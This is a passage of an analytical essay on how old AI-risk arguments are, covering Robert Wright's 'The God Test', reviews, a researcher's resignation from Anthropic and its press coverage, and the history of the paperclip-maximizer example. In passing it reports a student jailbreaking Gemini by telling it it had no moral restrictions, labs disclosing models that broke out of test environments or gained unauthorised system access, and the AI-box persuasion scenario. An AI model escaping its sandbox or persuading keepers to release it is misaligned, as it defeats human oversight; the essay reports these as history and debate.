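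| Unsettled objections | After critics raise them again | Opponents as well as allies | Replies |
| Forgotten texts | At any time | Nobody before a certain date | Little, except by accident |

No single row describes all the recent books. Yudkowsky and Soares changed their emphasis and their remedy, as members of a settled group might, and their supplement answers old objections at greater length. Wright cites chatbots that fix prices, the kind of evidence that advances in AI should produce, and his book came out when interest in such systems was high. Barrat and Bostrom quote Good, and Russell quotes Wiener. Good and Wiener both wrote after the computer arrived, which is consistent with Taylor and Dorin's claim that people seldom remember anything earlier.

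Missing citations are harder to interpret. When Wright left Good's name out of his opening chapter, he may not have known where the phrase "intelligence explosion" came from, or he may have thought that general readers wouldn't care. Readers can't tell which from the book alone, but they sometimes can from an author's other writing. If an author cites Good in a journal article but not in a popular book, the omission was deliberate.

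## How publishers, reviewers and the press judge what is new

Few readers can check how old a book's arguments are, so most rely on publishers, reviewers and journalists, who judge newness by different standards. A publisher has to persuade people to buy one book on AI rather than another, so it helps to call that book the first of its kind. Reviewers ask what a book adds for readers who already know the subject. News editors need an event, or a speaker who hasn't made the argument before.

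### What "The God Test" was first to do

On NetGalley, a website that offers early copies to reviewers and librarians, Simon & Schuster described *The God Test* as "the first book that sees AI not just as a technological tool" but as an evolutionary force that will change humanity's course. On its own website, Simon & Schuster instead calls the book the first "to capture the power behind the AI revolution". That description also mentions evolution, but does not claim the book is the first to connect it with AI. Both descriptions circulated months before publication, and of the Australian booksellers Readings and Angus & Robertson, one used the first and the other used the second.

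Nobody can test whether a book has captured the power behind a revolution. The claim about evolution is easier to check, and whether it holds depends on how narrowly one reads it.

| If the claim means the first… | An earlier example is… |
|---|---|
| text to treat machines as a force in evolution | Butler's letter to The Press, 1863 |
| book to do so | Butler's *Erewhon*, 1872 |
| nonfiction book to do so | Moravec's *Mind Children*, 1988 |
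| popular book since 2013 to do so | Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, 2017 |
| popular book to argue that users select AI systems for their character | none known |

The claim on NetGalley is wrong as it stands, because Moravec and Tegmark both wrote nonfiction that presented thinking machines as a new stage of evolution. Tegmark's title refers to a third stage of life, able to redesign its own body as well as its own mind. Simon & Schuster could fairly discount Butler as a precedent, since he wrote about steam engines rather than AI and *Erewhon* is satire.

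The scale of Wright's thesis isn't new either. Teilhard was writing about a worldwide mind in the first half of the twentieth century, long before Rozenshtein and Wright discussed AI as a threshold in the history of life. The New Republic points out that Teilhard's "Omega Point", a final stage of universal consciousness, strikingly resembles the later idea of a technological singularity.

Only Wright's argument about users may be new, and Hendrycks had already argued in 2023 that competition between companies would select for bad behaviour. It would be more accurate to call Wright's the first popular book to argue that customers select for chatbots that flatter them.

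### Reviewers and the readers they had in mind

Reviewers disagreed about how much *The God Test* adds, partly because they were writing for different readers. Kirkus Reviews (2026), a trade magazine that librarians and booksellers use to choose stock, treated much of the book as a survey of other people's ideas. It found the survey "somewhat meandering" but the overall case compelling. It also recommended Wright's summaries of earlier books as a reading list, and good summaries of old arguments give someone new to AI a reason to buy a book.

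After describing Wright's account of how language models work, the essayist George Scialabba (2026) remarked, "That much, most people already know." He was more interested in recent findings, such as that researchers can make a model flattering or truculent by adjusting individual neurons. He also noted that the main argument resembles that of Wright's *Nonzero* (1999), applied to AI, so Wright is partly repeating himself. The New Republic's reviewer, who had read *Nonzero* as a student, called the new book's evolutionary story "mostly hokum" but thought Wright explained the technology very well for lay readers.

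Reviewers who knew the technical debate were harder to please. *Book review*, the blog post that quotes Wright's examples of AI in human roles, says that one of Wright's aims was to warn people better than Yudkowsky had, and that he fell somewhat short. The blogger accepts that users put pressure on AI companies but doesn't see why that pressure is a bigger danger than those Yudkowsky describes.

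The blogger also thought one of Wright's criticisms was out of date. Wright argues that teaching people to spot fallacies does little good, because most bias comes from their desires. The blogger thought this might have been a fair criticism of Yudkowsky 15 or 20 years ago. Since then, Yudkowsky has helped found an organisation that teaches people to look for their own hidden motives.

Finite Ape's reviewer objected to Wright's claim in the book that language models in a sense "discovered" that words have meanings, and that researchers noticed only later. In 1950 the linguist Martin Joos had already defined the meaning of a unit of language by the probability of finding it alongside other units. In 1957 Charles Osgood proposed representing meanings as lists of numbers, and later researchers designed systems to learn such lists from text.

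The same reviewer doubted some of Wright's newer evidence, such as a student's exchange with Google's Gemini. The student told Gemini it had no moral restrictions, then asked for its feelings about humanity and a detailed plan. The reviewer thought a model trained on thousands of pages of science fiction would naturally respond to such a prompt by playing a rogue AI. The result is recent, but it is weak evidence of what Gemini would do unprompted. Even so, the reviewer thought most non-technical readers would learn something from Wright's history of AI, but recommended other books to anyone who mainly wants to understand the technology.

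### Jacob Coxon's resignation

An old argument can get more prominent press coverage than a book with a new one if somebody resigns over it. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In posts quoted at length in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

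Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both men added that current models could not cause extinction.

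Politicians responded on Wednesday. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* describes similar alarm from Republican senator Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left. The same day, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and California enacted a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. By Friday, Solender (2026) was reporting on the alarm in Washington for the news site Axios, in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. On September 14, Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering.

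Coxon's letter drew attention to bills that lawmakers were already writing, though The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. The three were presumably Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". Six members of the House had also proposed a bill on independent audits that month.

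The science writer Philip Ball objected in the British magazine Prospect that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were "nothing new". He cited Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's warnings and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and traced the underlying story back to *Frankenstein*, Butler and Čapek. He thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such a scramble, and was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from.

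Some of the politicians had also heard such warnings before. Cruz said that Coxon's posts reminded him of asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. Musk, who is far more famous than Coxon, had given a higher figure of 10–20%. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he already wanted Congress to pass.

### Why a resignation is news and an argument isn't

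In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how events become news, using four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to be reported, including whether it fits the rhythm of daily publication, is unexpected, is bad, and is easy to tell as a story about particular people. A resignation over fears that AI could end the world meets all these conditions. An argument from 1863 isn't tied to a particular day, so an editor has no reason to run it today rather than next month.

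Galtung and Ruge also thought that news does better when it fits what people already expect, so that in this sense news is "olds". This is consistent with their point about the unexpected, by which they meant unexpected events within a familiar subject. Coxon's resignation surprised people, but they already knew his message from films and earlier warnings. Because the argument was old, readers needed no introduction to it, which may have helped the story. The twelve factors are hypotheses, however, and they better explain why editors would run such a story than why this one spread so far.

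The News International names Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as insiders who spoke out before Coxon, and The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) presented his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from the industry. But The Korea Times reported that lawmakers reacted more broadly to it than to earlier statements by AI company staff.

Ball suggests the posts may have been a final straw amid growing unease about AI. The timing supports him, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Hubinger's reply probably mattered too, because reporters often have to choose between a departing employee's word and the company's denial, and here a senior researcher agreed with the critic.

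The closest precedent is Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026), in its article on Wright, recalls that Hinton expressed regret about what he had created. His change of mind was newsworthy even though his argument was also familiar by then. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

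Hinton had helped to invent the technology and was well known before he resigned, so editors could report his own opinion as news. Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, whose posts were newsworthy largely for what he said about his colleagues. Hinton became part of the later story on September 9, when he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball complains that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could answer only "Wow. Oh my god."

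### What an insider can and can't tell us

Ball thinks journalists assumed that the people who make a technology know best how dangerous it is. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants reporters to draw on many more kinds of expertise. He adds that the press tends to believe people in the industry, whether they are hopeful or afraid, and to ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics.

On another reading, a witness can supply new evidence for an old argument. People have long feared flying, but it would still be worth reporting if an airline's mechanics said they wouldn't let their families on board. This defends the coverage of some of Coxon's claims better than others.

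Coxon was in a good position to say what his colleagues thought. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes his statement that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon says he left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere. But he also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, so his phrase "the people building AI" is too broad.

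His evidence about companies cutting corners is weaker. He told Axios, as Mint reports, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the pressure to race to have that effect later. This is the competition argument again, which people who have never worked at Anthropic can also make.

Insiders have even less of an advantage in estimating the chance of extinction. A researcher who works on pretraining can see how quickly models are improving, which matters to the argument. But nobody at any company has observed a superintelligence, so Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement.

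Such judgements can still be evidence. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks an insider is twice as likely to express fear if the danger is real as if it isn't. One insider's statement should then raise the reader's estimate to about 10%. Five such statements, treated as independent, would raise it to 63%. But people who work together and read the same books may have picked up the fear from one another, in which case five statements are little better evidence than one. Reporters who find a second and third worried researcher at the same company should be careful about presenting them as confirmation.

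Ball is therefore right about coverage that treated the extinction estimate as a finding. He is less convincing when he dismisses the whole episode as nothing new. Anthropic's head of alignment science says that the company, as of 2026, has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Neither Butler nor Bostrom could have reported that, and it matters even to people who think superintelligence is far off.

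Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will distract governments from the technology they already have. His worry doesn't apply very well to the main proposals in September 2026, because the independent audits they include would cover present models too.

### Original and derivative at once

Scholars also disagree about what counts as original. According to *Concepts of Originality in the Natural Science, Medical, and Engineering Disciplines* (2018), people have long thought of originality in science as discovery. In *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (2004), Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard found a much wider range of meanings. They analysed 71 interviews with scholars who had served on twelve panels in five fellowship competitions. Only one of the competitions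 mentioned originality in its guidelines, but almost all the panellists cared about it. The panellists described work as original 217 times, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into seven types. The last column of this table applies those types to Wright's book.

| What is original | Share of mentions | In *The God Test* |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 31% | AI as part of the whole history of life, much as Wright treated human society in *Nonzero* |
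| Theory | 18% | A link between what users want and how AI systems behave |
| Topic | 15% | Little, since many books on AI had appeared by 2026 |
| Data | 13% | Examples from recent AI models, mostly other people's |
| Method | 12% | None |
| Neglected region or period | 6% | None |
| Results | 4% | None of its own |

Two reviewers could agree on every entry in the last column and still reach opposite verdicts on the book's originality, because one looks for discoveries and finds almost none, while the other looks for a fresh approach and may find a good deal. Of the 40 mentions of "original theory", only 5 referred to a new theory, while 24 were praise for connecting ideas or bringing existing work together. By that standard, a book that combines Butler's argument with Teilhard's philosophy and the behaviour of chatbots can be original even if each part is old.

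People in different fields also look for different things. Historians mentioned an original approach in 43% of their descriptions, compared with 18% for social scientists, who were more interested in new methods. So a historian might like Wright's long view of AI more than a sociologist would.

These figures may not apply directly to book reviews. The panellists were mostly judging research proposals, which helps to explain why they seldom mentioned results. Organisers had also chosen several of them for their openness to interdisciplinary work, so they may have been unusually fond of combinations.

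Newsrooms give a lot of weight to new speakers and recent events, but neither is among the seven types. Coxon's posts contained no new theory and hardly any new argument, yet they drew more than 125 million views. A journalist could correctly call them a major story while a scholar correctly called them derivative. A derivative book can also become a major story if its author has just left a well-known company or if it comes out in the week of an accident.

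"Derivative" was a harsh criticism among the panellists. Guetzkow and his co-authors found that panellists also judged the researcher's character in about 41% of their comments on originality or its absence. They described people with original proposals as bold, honest and independent, and people without them as lazy, complacent or trendy. One historian was suspicious of doctoral projects spun off from a supervisor's work because they left the student's own interests in doubt.

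That suspicion is reasonable when the writer is a student learning to do independent research, but less so when an author repeats a warning because the danger hasn't gone away. Yudkowsky and Soares had been making their case for years, so it would be unreasonable to accuse them of following a fashion.

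## How credit for the ideas is assigned

An author who repeats an old argument may owe credit to the person who made it first. Scientists usually credit whoever published an idea first, and they have fought over priority at least since Newton and Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus. Writers on AI risk have no settled custom for assigning credit. They publish in journals, trade books, mailing lists and forums, and people still dispute who thought of their most famous example, the machine that makes paperclips.

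### Four ideas from the sociology of science

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people usually make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would have had more if other researchers hadn't stopped working when they learned that someone had already made the discovery. He also pointed out that several people had thought of his theory before him.

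Chance alone would produce many multiple discoveries. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 37% of the apples are chosen by no one, another 37% by one man, and 26% by two or more. So about 42% of the apples that anyone chooses have more than one claimant, without any copying. Thinkers who read the same books tend to arrive at the same ideas, which makes multiple discoveries more common and harder to tell from borrowing.

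Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes two works from 1966 in which rivalry between nations puts a machine in charge of the world, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and C. Maxwell Cade's forecast about "mechanical ministers." If neither man knew of the other's work, this was a multiple discovery in Merton's sense.

Merton's second idea explains who gets the credit in such cases. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that when a famous scientist and an obscure one make the same discovery, or write a paper together, the famous one gets most of the credit. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Merton's own paper is an example, because it relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel prizewinners, and he later admitted that she should have been its co-author.

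A forgotten text can also resurface because its author became famous for other work. Taylor and Dorin credit the historian Tiziano Raffaelli with getting Alfred Marshall's 1867 talk on evolving machines into print in 1994. If Marshall hadn't become a great economist, probably nobody would have gone through the papers he read to a Cambridge debating club.

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, partly as a joke, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law and said that Merton had discovered it. Some writers on AI call a machine's tendencies to protect itself and gather resources "Omohundro drives", after Omohundro's 2008 paper, but Muehlhauser found both tendencies in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel. The name is reasonable, since Omohundro gave a general argument and Ryan told a story about one program, but it is a poor guide to who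 had the idea first.

In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton described how people can stop citing the source of a successful idea, which he called "obliteration by incorporation." Physicists, for example, no longer cite Newton when they mention gravity, because everyone knows where the idea came from.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make. The line is from I. J. Good in 1965, but none of the paper's ten references is to him. Bostrom does cite Vinge, who had quoted Good, so a reader could trace the line back that way. Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example also appears without credit. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a page in the forum's shared encyclopedia, describes a machine that turns all available matter into computers to solve the problem, but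 doesn't mention Minsky.

Unlike people who use Newton's law of gravity, most readers in these cases don't know whose idea it is. Most people who read that AI could be our last invention have never heard of Good, because specialists came to treat the phrase as common property and repeated it without his name.

### Paperclips in March and August 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclip machine is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the extropian mailing list on March 11, 2003. He was explaining why he was disturbed by a class of hostile AI that would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be extremely effective, permanently hostile and not sentient.

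Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips in half a sentence, without explaining how the machine would end up with paperclips as its goal or what it would do to get them. He also didn't present the example as new, so he may have used it before.

Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from July 28 to August 2, 2003, and put it on his website within days. He mentions paperclips twice in it. He first uses them to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He also uses them to illustrate a risk, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the resulting machine turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

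Neither passage includes anyone who wants paperclips, a character added in later retellings. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a popular book about people who work to prevent disasters, writes that Bostrom imagined an AI "being tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory". That task isn't in the 2003 paper. The retellings therefore resemble Wiener's bottle factory more closely than Bostrom's original does, in which the programmers simply get the goal wrong.

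Bostrom also cites Yudkowsky for the AI-box experiment, which he offers as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence confined to a text screen might persuade its keepers to release it. He cites Yudkowsky's long design study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, for the recommendation that the machine's top goal should be friendliness, but he cites no one for the paperclip example.

Bostrom cites no source for the paperclip example, which is slight evidence that he thought of it himself. Both of the Yudkowsky texts he cites were web pages, so he was willing to credit informal work by a writer with no academic post. But he may have seen paperclips as a throwaway illustration, and scholars rarely cite sources for those. He could also have heard the example in conversation and forgotten where it came from.

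### Checking a forum investigation

A forum user later asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to investigate who was first. Claude compared archived copies of Bostrom's website, searched two mailing lists, and concluded that the evidence was consistent with independent invention. Its description of Bostrom's citations matches the paper, but two other parts of its account are inconsistent with the original texts.

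The first concerns SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The account dates the earliest discussion of paperclips there to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) discussed them there on February 15 of that year, in reply to Keith Henson. Henson had suggested that a paperclip machine might think about what paperclips are for and switch to making report covers. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" The four-month error doesn't change who was first. But the search missed a message that uses the word "paperclips" repeatedly, so its failure to find anything from before March 2003 is weaker evidence than it looks.

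The second argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented the paperclip example separately rests on an inference about what each man meant. According to the investigation, Bostrom was describing a machine whose makers specify the wrong goal, while Yudkowsky was describing one that ends up with a goal nobody specified. Yudkowsky did explain the example that way in 2018, when he wrote of tiny molecular structures that happen to resemble paperclips. But his March 2003 message doesn't mention molecules or explain where the goal comes from. In a 2004 message, he told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds more like a machine that does what its makers built it to do. He may already have had the 2018 explanation in mind, but the surviving texts from 2003 and 2004 don't show it.

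So the question of priority has several answers, depending on what someone means by the paperclip example.

| What the example includes | Earliest text found |
|---|---|
| A machine intelligence devoted to making paperclips | Yudkowsky's message, March 11, 2003 |
| The argument that a superintelligence could have such a goal and would defend it | Bostrom's paper, August 2003 |
| The Earth and parts of space turned into paperclip factories | Bostrom's paper, August 2003 |
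| Molecules shaped like paperclips, as an aim nobody intended | Yudkowsky's later explanations, from 2018 |

On the public record, Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclip machine first and Bostrom first published an argument with it. We can't tell who thought of it first. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written the passage before March 11, but no dated draft has been found. We also don't know whether either man got the idea from the other. Both belonged to the extropian list, and Ough says they often corresponded. The printed version of Bostrom's paper may differ from the copy on his website, which he describes as slightly revised.

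Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller message about the molecular version. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and nobody has publicly done so. Muehlhauser wrote that the extropian list's discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among its members. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The missing message is unlikely to be in the years that remain closed, since Yudkowsky was no older than 16 at the end of 1995, and private emails are a better place to look.

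### How the encyclopedia changed its answer

For years, LessWrong's encyclopedia credited the paperclip maximizer to Bostrom. An early version of its article *Paperclip maximizer* introduced the machine with the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)". The same words appear in the September 2020 version and in a copy labelled 2022.

Editors then changed who was credited in LessWrong's article on the paperclip maximizer. According to the site's revision history, one version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and a later one credited Yudkowsky alone, for a message to the extropian list. By April 5, 2023, two months after Yudkowsky offered his reward, the article was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. It still quoted Bostrom's line about turning the Earth into paperclip factories, but its description of the idea no longer named him.

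Some of these changes improved the article. The March message is earlier than the paper, and the old article ignored it. The editors had also first stated as fact that the example was originally about an aim that nobody gave the machine. They changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, which makes clear that the evidence is his own recollection. However, the article now describes the machine in the extropian message as a collector of "molecular squiggles", although the only message anyone has found refers to ordinary paperclips.

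The Matthew effect could explain why Ough credits Bostrom alone, even though the same chapter calls Yudkowsky brilliant. Bostrom taught at Oxford and wrote a bestseller, while Yudkowsky left school early and taught himself. But Bostrom also published a passage that other writers could quote and cite, which is easier to use than half a sentence on a mailing list. Nobody can separate the two causes in a single case. Yudkowsky is arguably the more famous of the two on LessWrong, which he founded. One forum post in 2011 had "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario" in its title, when the encyclopedia was still crediting Bostrom.

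### Did George Eliot borrow from Butler?

Samuel Butler had a similar grievance against George Eliot. He thought she had "cribbed" a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) from his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", is a dialogue about machines that reproduce and evolve by natural selection while human minds and bodies waste away.

Eliot's book closely resembles *Erewhon*, since both combine evolving machines with declining humans. She could easily have read *Erewhon* or picked up its ideas at second hand. Taylor and Dorin describe the English intellectuals of the period as a closely connected group who exchanged ideas freely across science, philosophy and literature. Eliot's narrator's remark that such ideas were floating about like germs fits that picture, though a suspicious reader might also take it as a sly admission of borrowing.

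Taylor and Dorin mention Butler's accusation in a footnote and conclude only that "the reality is more complicated", leaving the details to their book on the subject. Their caution seems right, because the dates show only that borrowing was possible, which is true of every text that appeared after 1872.

Butler had reason to know that a resemblance between books does not prove copying. Some readers had suspected him of copying Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), whose title Eliot's chapter echoes, in *Erewhon*. In the preface to his second edition, Butler replied that he had all but finished his book before he saw the first advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's, and he gave the date on which he had taken the manuscript to a publisher. This is good evidence that he worked independently. Eliot left no comparable evidence, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom has produced any for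 the paperclip example.

### Who gets onto the list of forerunners

Most authors take their forerunners from someone else's list instead of searching old newspapers and mailing lists, so the compiler's choices can last for years. Muehlhauser's timeline has had this kind of influence. For example, pedrochaves's later history of the subject summarises it.

Muehlhauser said at the start that he would include "significant novel ideas and arguments related to AI as a potential catastrophic risk" up to 1993. He excluded texts that only discussed whether AI was possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, and texts that only predicted when it would arrive. The rule is clear and sensible, but it gives the credit to whoever said something first, even if somebody else said it better or to more people.

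The timeline does not mention Norbert Wiener. It credits the danger of literal-minded machines to Jack Williamson's 1947 story, published two years before Wiener's rejected newspaper article was written, so the rule could justify leaving him out. But Muehlhauser adds a note of related works after many entries, and the note for Williamson includes Isaac Asimov, a 1974 article on whether robots can be moral, and a 1984 afterword by Minsky. Wiener's article in *Science* was earlier than two of those and more influential than most of them, so its absence looks like an oversight.

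Some novelists benefited from the rule, since Ryan, Jones and Williamson all have entries. Eliot and E. M. Forster don't, although Forster's *The Machine Stops* includes an idea found in none of the listed works, that people can die from depending on a machine that isn't hostile to them. Every author named in the timeline is a man, and apart from Karel Čapek nearly all of them published in English. Čapek is also the only foreign-language author whom Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly in English, discuss at length. It helped that his play gave English the word "robot".

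The Polish writer Stanisław Lem has received less credit. His *Summa Technologiae* (1964) discusses machines that would amplify human intelligence and has a section on the dangers of letting such machines govern. It had no complete English translation until 2013, the year after Muehlhauser published his timeline. Similar books may exist in Russian, Japanese or German, and someone relying on English lists would not learn of them.

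Early critics are harder to include. The reader who complained that the timeline left out sceptics argued that people don't criticise an idea until it has become popular. This is often true, so any list with an early cut-off date will favour believers. But when Muehlhauser asked for a critic from before 1993, a better answer would have been Arthur Samuel's 1960 refutation of Wiener. Nobody in the discussion mentioned it, perhaps because the history left out Wiener too.

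### Is tracing priority worth the effort?

Another reader told Muehlhauser that the timeline probably hadn't been worth his time. The reader wrote that most people on the forum had little interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI now.

Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He defended the project by arguing that an accurate history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had contributed, and would help predict how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that everyone had forgotten, but he hadn't found one. Someone else added that the timeline would at least show casual readers that publications on the subject went back decades.

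His first reason is the best. A newcomer who thinks one person invented the whole case may judge it by their opinion of that person. The timeline shows that at least a dozen people contributed to it, including a mathematician, a playwright and a robot-builder. A similar list would be just as useful for the objections, which are also older than most people who use them realise.

A timeline can't establish how many people discovered an idea independently, because it doesn't show who had read or talked to whom. It places Turing 88 years after Butler, for example, but doesn't show that Turing had read *Erewhon*, so a reader could mistakenly count the two as independent.

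Muehlhauser found no forgotten ideas in the texts he looked at. This is mild evidence that the people who developed the modern case had reached or absorbed most of what was in those texts, but it isn't evidence about the texts he missed.

### Journal papers, trade books and forums

Academic authors follow the strictest rules. They must cite the source of any idea that isn't their own or common knowledge, and referees may send a paper back if it overlooks earlier work. But referees can only ask for work they know about, and they tend to check claims more carefully than illustrations. Bostrom's 2003 paper met the ordinary standard in most respects, though a reference to Good would have improved it.

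A trade book has an editor and perhaps a fact-checker, but usually no referees. Its author may put sources in endnotes, in the acknowledgements or nowhere. Notes still help readers check the sources. Ough puts one after his quotation from Bostrom, so readers can find the paper and see that the factory's request isn't in it.

People on forums and mailing lists give credit with a link or a name, and often don't give it at all, but others can object at once. In 2006, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, protested on the SL4 mailing list about how a draft by Yudkowsky cited his proposal for making AI safe (Hibbard 2006). Yudkowsky replied that the problem he described applied to Hibbard's proposed methods in general, and Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had shown this. Hibbard thought he was being blamed for a mistake he hadn't made, not denied credit, and he could say so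 before the paper appeared. If the citation had been in a printed book, he would have had to write to the publisher and hope for a correction in a second edition.

Forums are bad at preserving credit, however. Editors can rewrite an article overnight, as they did with the paperclips, and many contributors use pseudonyms. Muehlhauser says that important ideas later developed by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel first came up in hundreds of discussions on the extropian list. Some of the people who proposed them will never get credit, because the early discussions are private and participants may not remember who said what.

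How much credit a popular author should give earlier writers depends on which of these standards applies. Under a journal's rules, an author who retells the paperclip story should cite both the 2003 message and the 2003 paper and mark any additions. That is too much to ask for every example in a book for general readers, but it seems fair to ask the author to name the source of any quotation, distinctive phrase or borrowed example, if only in the notes, and to say where the main argument comes from. Wright could have done this for "intelligence explosion" by adding "as I. J. Good called it". Authors needn't trace each idea back to 1863, but an author who claims to be the first to say something should check whether anyone said it earlier.

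Forum writers are expected to do less research but to be more open. They should link to whatever prompted the idea and correct the text when somebody finds an earlier source. Both sets of customs apply to authors who turn years of forum posts into a book, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in part. These authors should tell readers that they made the same case years earlier, and they should thank the commenters who improved it, by pseudonym if necessary.

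## Whether an argument's age counts for or against it

Readers who learn that a warning about machines is 60 or 160 years old can draw opposite conclusions. Some trust it less because people have given the warning so often and the disaster hasn't come, while others trust it more because people still make the argument after critics have had so long to refute it.

### The prophets who were wrong

*The Original AI Doomer* (Anslow, 2023) makes the case for doubting older arguments about machine danger. Anslow wrote the essay for Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past scares over new technology that has also covered a campaign against artificial ice and a 1912 fight over fake photographs.

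According to Anslow, Wiener admitted that Butler's predictions hadn't come true but argued that machines had since advanced so quickly that things were now different. Newspapers ran alarming headlines and presented Wiener as a better-educated Butler. Today Hinton and Yudkowsky give similar warnings, and the press takes them just as seriously. Anslow concludes ironically that "this time — like last time — it is different", although Wiener's prophecies failed just as Butler's had.

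He implies his conclusion through irony, but the reasoning is easy to infer. People predicted in the 1860s and again around 1960 that machines would rule, and they were wrong both times. Each new prophet explains away the earlier failures by saying that machines have changed, so the present prophets deserve little trust.

That is a sensible way to treat a forecaster with a bad record. Whether it works here depends on how surprising the years without a disaster are, and on what Butler and Wiener predicted.

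### 163 quiet years

If machines had had a 1% chance of taking over in every year since Butler's letter of 1863, the chance of reaching 2026 without a takeover would be 0.99¹⁶³, or about 19%. The absence of a takeover would then be mildly surprising, but far too weak as evidence to rule out the 1% figure. It is much harder to reconcile with higher figures.

| Chance of takeover each year | Chance of 163 quiet years |
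|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 44% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.02% |

Someone who started out undecided between a 1% yearly risk and no risk should now give the 1% figure a probability of about 16%, so Anslow's argument has some merit on these assumptions.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years also works out at roughly 1% a year, but he was not talking about the machines of 1863. The calculation's weakness is that it treats a steam engine, an adding machine and an AI agent as equally likely to take over the world.

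If takeover requires an ability that machines have lacked, such as outwitting the people in charge of them for months, there was no chance of takeover while they lacked it. Believers and sceptics would both have expected no takeover in 1900, so its absence isn't evidence for either side. If machines had gained the ability three years ago, only those three years would count, and even a 10% yearly risk would leave a 73% chance of no takeover in that time.

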